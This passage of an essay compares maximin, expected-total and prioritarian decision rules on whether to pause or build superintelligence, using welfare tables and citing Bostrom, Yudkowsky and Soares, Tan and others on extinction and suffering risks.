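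Pausing does well by totals in this example because it gives up almost nothing. If most people would instead live at +40 rather than +80 without advanced AI, and one would still live at −100, the total would fall to about 400 billion. Pausing would then have the higher expected total only if building carried a risk of extinction above about 50 per cent. Worst-state maximin would still favour pausing at any risk of extinction, because 400 billion is more than the total of 0 if humanity dies out. Sunstein's advice to ask how much caution gives up would make a difference in this case, but the rule doesn't take that into account.

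### Adding worse outcomes

The next table varies the possible outcomes of each option. Each cell on the right gives the figure for building, the figure for pausing, and the winning option, in that order.

| Building may lead to | Pausing may lead to | Lowest individual welfare | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, E or M | F | −99, −100: build | −990 billion, 800 billion: pause |
| G, E or everyone at −101 | F | −101, −100: pause | −1,010 billion, 800 billion: pause |
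| G or E | F or E | 0, −100: build | 0, 0: tie |
| G, E or everyone at −101 | F, E or everyone at −101 | −101, −101: tie | −1,010 billion, −1,010 billion: tie |

Worst-off-person maximin favours building even when it might lead to M, where all ten billion people live at −99. G, E and M all rank above F, so the rule would favour building even if M were certain. If everyone in M were two points lower, at −101, the rule would favour pausing.

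That reversal comes entirely from taking the minimum over states. With a 10 per cent chance of everyone living at −101 and a 90 per cent chance of G, building has an expected lowest welfare of +61.9, far above −100. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person but weighs outcomes by their probability would therefore still build. Worst-state maximin already favoured pausing, and still does, since the change only makes the result of building worse.

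#### Extinction from other causes

Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because other powerful technologies threaten human survival. For example, an engineered pandemic might kill everyone during a pause. Adding this possibility doesn't affect worst-off-person maximin, because pausing already scores −100, which is lower than E's value of 0.

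It does affect worst-state maximin, because extinction is now the worst result of both options, so they tie no matter how likely it is under each. But if building could also lead to M, pausing would win again, because its worst total would be 0 and building's would be −990 billion. So other extinction risks change this rule's result only if extinction is the worst outcome building could lead to.

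Extinction is also possible if only one company or country pauses, because a competitor may build the same AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure ruins everyone, whoever caused it. Each competitor would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whether it or its rival deployed first, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two. In this model, a larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone, and it widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy AI at an expected loss.

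Tan's competitors maximise expected payoffs, but worst-state maximin wouldn't restrain them either, because the worst total is the same whether they build or wait. In a race where one side's restraint made ruin less likely, the lower risk would count in favour of restraint in a comparison of expected payoffs, but not under worst-state maximin, because the worst total would stay the same.

#### Suffering under either option

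A pause could also end in mass suffering. One way it might backfire, according to Bostrom, is by creating a strong control apparatus to enforce it, which could push the future in a totalitarian direction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) says that a permanent global dictatorship could be anything from "maximally good" to "maximally bad", depending on what the dictator wants.

If both options might leave everyone at −101, they tie under both rules. A slight difference between the two worst outcomes would break the tie, so the verdict depends on exactly how terrible someone imagines each to be. The rules can also disagree about which worst outcome is worse. Suppose the worst result of building is a trillion AI minds at −90, and the worst result of pausing is a dictatorship in which ten billion people live at −101. The worst-off individual rule favors building, because −90 is better than −101,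 while the worst total rule favors pausing, because −1.01 trillion is much better than −90 trillion.

### If an empty future has no rank, or past lives count

Setting E to a positive value, or to plus infinity, wouldn't change the verdict in the original table. Worst-off-person maximin would favour pausing there only if E were below −100, which means treating an empty future as worse than one where everybody lives at −100.

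If E has no place in the ranking, one of building's possible states has no value, so building has no lowest value. A supporter of worst-off-person maximin could decline to judge any option that might lead to extinction, but in practice every option might. Or they could ignore the states in which nobody lives. Building would then score +80 in the original table instead of 0, and extinction would never count against any option. The rule would still favor pausing when building might leave everyone at −101. Worst-state maximin gives the same verdicts as before, because E's total is still 0.

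Counting past lives makes a bigger difference. Suppose the worst life so far was at −100, the AI's victims die painlessly, and nobody ends up below that level. Then extinction, G, M and F all have a lowest welfare of −100, and building ties with pausing in the original table. Every other version above is also a tie, except the one where building, but not pausing, might leave everyone at −101. Pausing wins there, unless somebody in the past has already lived at −101 or below. Totals are less affected, because the past cancels out if its total is the same in every state.

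### Counting only people who are already alive

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of existing people. It sets aside future generations and digital minds that might matter morally, so it leaves out the people who count in these tables. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them soon.

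In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left on average if nobody ever launches superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the risk of failure is x, a launch gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

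Worst-state maximin gives a different answer with the same figures. If we measure an outcome by the total years existing people have left, a failed launch leaves zero and never launching leaves an average of 40 per person, so the rule forbids a launch at any risk above zero. But if some other catastrophe might kill everyone tomorrow, the worst case for never launching is also zero years, and the options tie.

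Bostrom's more detailed models assume that research gradually makes AI safer, and calculate the best time to launch it. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays if the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year.

| Risk of failure now | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 20% | 8.1 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years |

In all three cases with a delay, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would then cut the risk by almost 2 percentage points. But about one person in 40 would die of other causes during that year and miss a launch with an 81 per cent chance of success, a loss about as large as the gain from the lower risk.

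Bostrom also considers people who are cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. A degree of caution typical of health economics research has only a modest effect on the best delay. When the initial risk is 50 per cent, this caution lengthens the delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years in a version of the model where life after a successful launch is twice as good and people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. Worst-state maximin would rule out a launch for as long as any risk remained. The usual evidence that people dislike risk supports this moderate caution much better than it supports worst-state maximin.

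#### Priority for the worse-off

People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed AI launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait long. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse-off, which is a version of the Priority View rather than maximin, is likely to favour an earlier launch.

Absolute priority could lead to a much more extreme conclusion. Suppose one person's life so far totals −60 and will end at −100 without superintelligence. A successful launch would cure this person and bring the total to +40, while a failed one would kill them now, at −60. Everyone else's life stays above zero whatever happens.

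| | Lowest welfare among existing people |
|---|---|
| Never launch | −100 |
| Successful launch | +40 |
| Failed launch | −60 |

Worst-off-person maximin favours launching even if failure is certain, because a painless death spares this person further suffering. The good years that billions of others would lose don't affect the verdict. It would change if someone else's life stood at −110 and was about to improve, because a failed launch would leave that person at −110.

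Bostrom's prioritarian argument avoids this result because it still gives weight to the lives of the others. It also shows that concern for the worst-off doesn't automatically favour caution about AI. Someone desperately ill may have good reason to want a risky cure that healthy people would rather wait for.

### When failure is almost certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025, want nations to ban advanced AI worldwide. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, that both of them would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But they think rushing would kill everyone and so destroy the benefits too. They see the real choice as between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly.

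This argument relies on what will probably happen rather than on a rule for avoiding the worst case. If building is almost certain to cause extinction, pausing has a far higher expected total, so nobody needs maximin to prefer it. Yudkowsky also answers the argument that people who are dying now will lose their lives because of a delay. He replies that superintelligence would kill them too, and that they have better chances with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and brain preservation, which aims to keep people's brains intact until medicine can revive them.

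The dispute with Bostrom is therefore largely about facts. Under his simplest model, launching immediately is also the wrong choice if the risk is 99 per cent. Under his timing model, the best choice at that risk is never to launch if there is no progress on safety, and to delay for years if progress is steady. The two sides still disagree about how well people could live without superintelligence, and about whether a long ban would lead to a safe launch or merely leave billions of people to die of old age.

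Yudkowsky and Soares rank extinction far below continued human life. Worst-state maximin also ranks extinction lower when continuing is certain to lead to F. Worst-off-person maximin conflicts with their view even if they are right about the danger, because in the original table it ranks certain extinction above F. The page doesn't compare extinction with a future of mass suffering, so it doesn't show how they would rank E and M.

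### When suffering is worse than extinction

Some writers on AI safety think enormous suffering is the worst thing AI could cause, worse than extinction. They call this a *suffering risk*, or s-risk. One example is Knutsson's worry that advanced AI might fill space with suffering minds.

Someone can rank such a future below an empty one without accepting maximin. M ranks below E by total welfare, by negative utilitarianism and, if E is neutral, by the worst-off person. But someone who fears mass suffering because so many would suffer has good reason to prefer F to M, while worst-off-person maximin ranks M above F.

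Fear of mass suffering does not require a worst-case rule about risk either. Suppose building leads either to G or to a trillion AI minds at −150 each, while pausing leads to the less prosperous future, with a total of about 400 billion. The bad outcome totals −150 trillion, so even a small chance of it greatly lowers the expected total. The next table shows how likely failure would have to be for pausing to have the higher expected total.

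| Method of comparison | If failure means extinction | If failure means a trillion minds at −150 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | above about 50% | above about 0.27% |
| Expected lowest welfare | never | above about 78% |
| Lowest total in any state | any chance above zero | any chance above zero |
| Lowest individual welfare in any state | never | any chance above zero |

Expected total welfare favours pausing once the chance of the terrible outcome reaches about one in 370. Expected lowest welfare favours pausing only if that chance exceeds 78 per cent, because a trillion victims count no more than one. People who worry about AI suffering because of its scale would therefore find worst-off-person maximin a poor way to express that concern. Those who think no amount of happiness makes up for terrible suffering can't accept expected total welfare either, though they too may weigh outcomes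 by probability.

### Making a disaster less likely

OpenAI's proposal also ranks a world without superintelligence above one that has lost control to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of what happens to them. This ranking leaves open how large a chance of losing control would be acceptable. OpenAI suggests that developers should have to show they have enough safeguards before they pass each new level of capability, but the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be.

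Amodei accepts more explicitly that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but he thinks the right choices can make them very small. He considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

Worst-state maximin assigns no value to reducing a risk without eliminating it. Suppose building now has a 50 per cent chance of leading to G and otherwise causes extinction, and a few years of safety research would raise the chance of success to 70 per cent. Delay raises the expected total from 400 billion to 560 billion, ignoring the lives lived in the meantime. The lowest total is 0 in both cases, so the rule ranks the two options equally. Worst-off-person maximin ranks delay below building at once if even one child born during the delay will live at −100, since building at once has a worst value of 0.

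A precautionary argument can avoid this problem by requiring people to reduce a risk, not to eliminate it. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to mitigate the threat of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. They base the obligation on the precautionary principle and the human right to life. A state could fulfil such a duty by making extinction less likely, but worst-state maximin wouldn't count that as an improvement.

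Bostrom once proposed another rule, *Maxipok*, which does count lowering a risk as an improvement. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Maxipok therefore favours the safety research in the example above. But it gives no reason to prefer E to M, because extinction and lasting universal misery both count as catastrophes.

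*Beyond Existential Risk* criticises Maxipok with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If survival without the government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, and so does worst-state maximin, because the worst outcome is worth 95 with the government and 0 without it.

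Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the government becomes a permanent tyranny, with a total below zero. Maxipok still favours the government, because one in a million is much less than 1 per cent. Worst-state maximin now favours going without it and accepting the 1 per cent risk of extinction.
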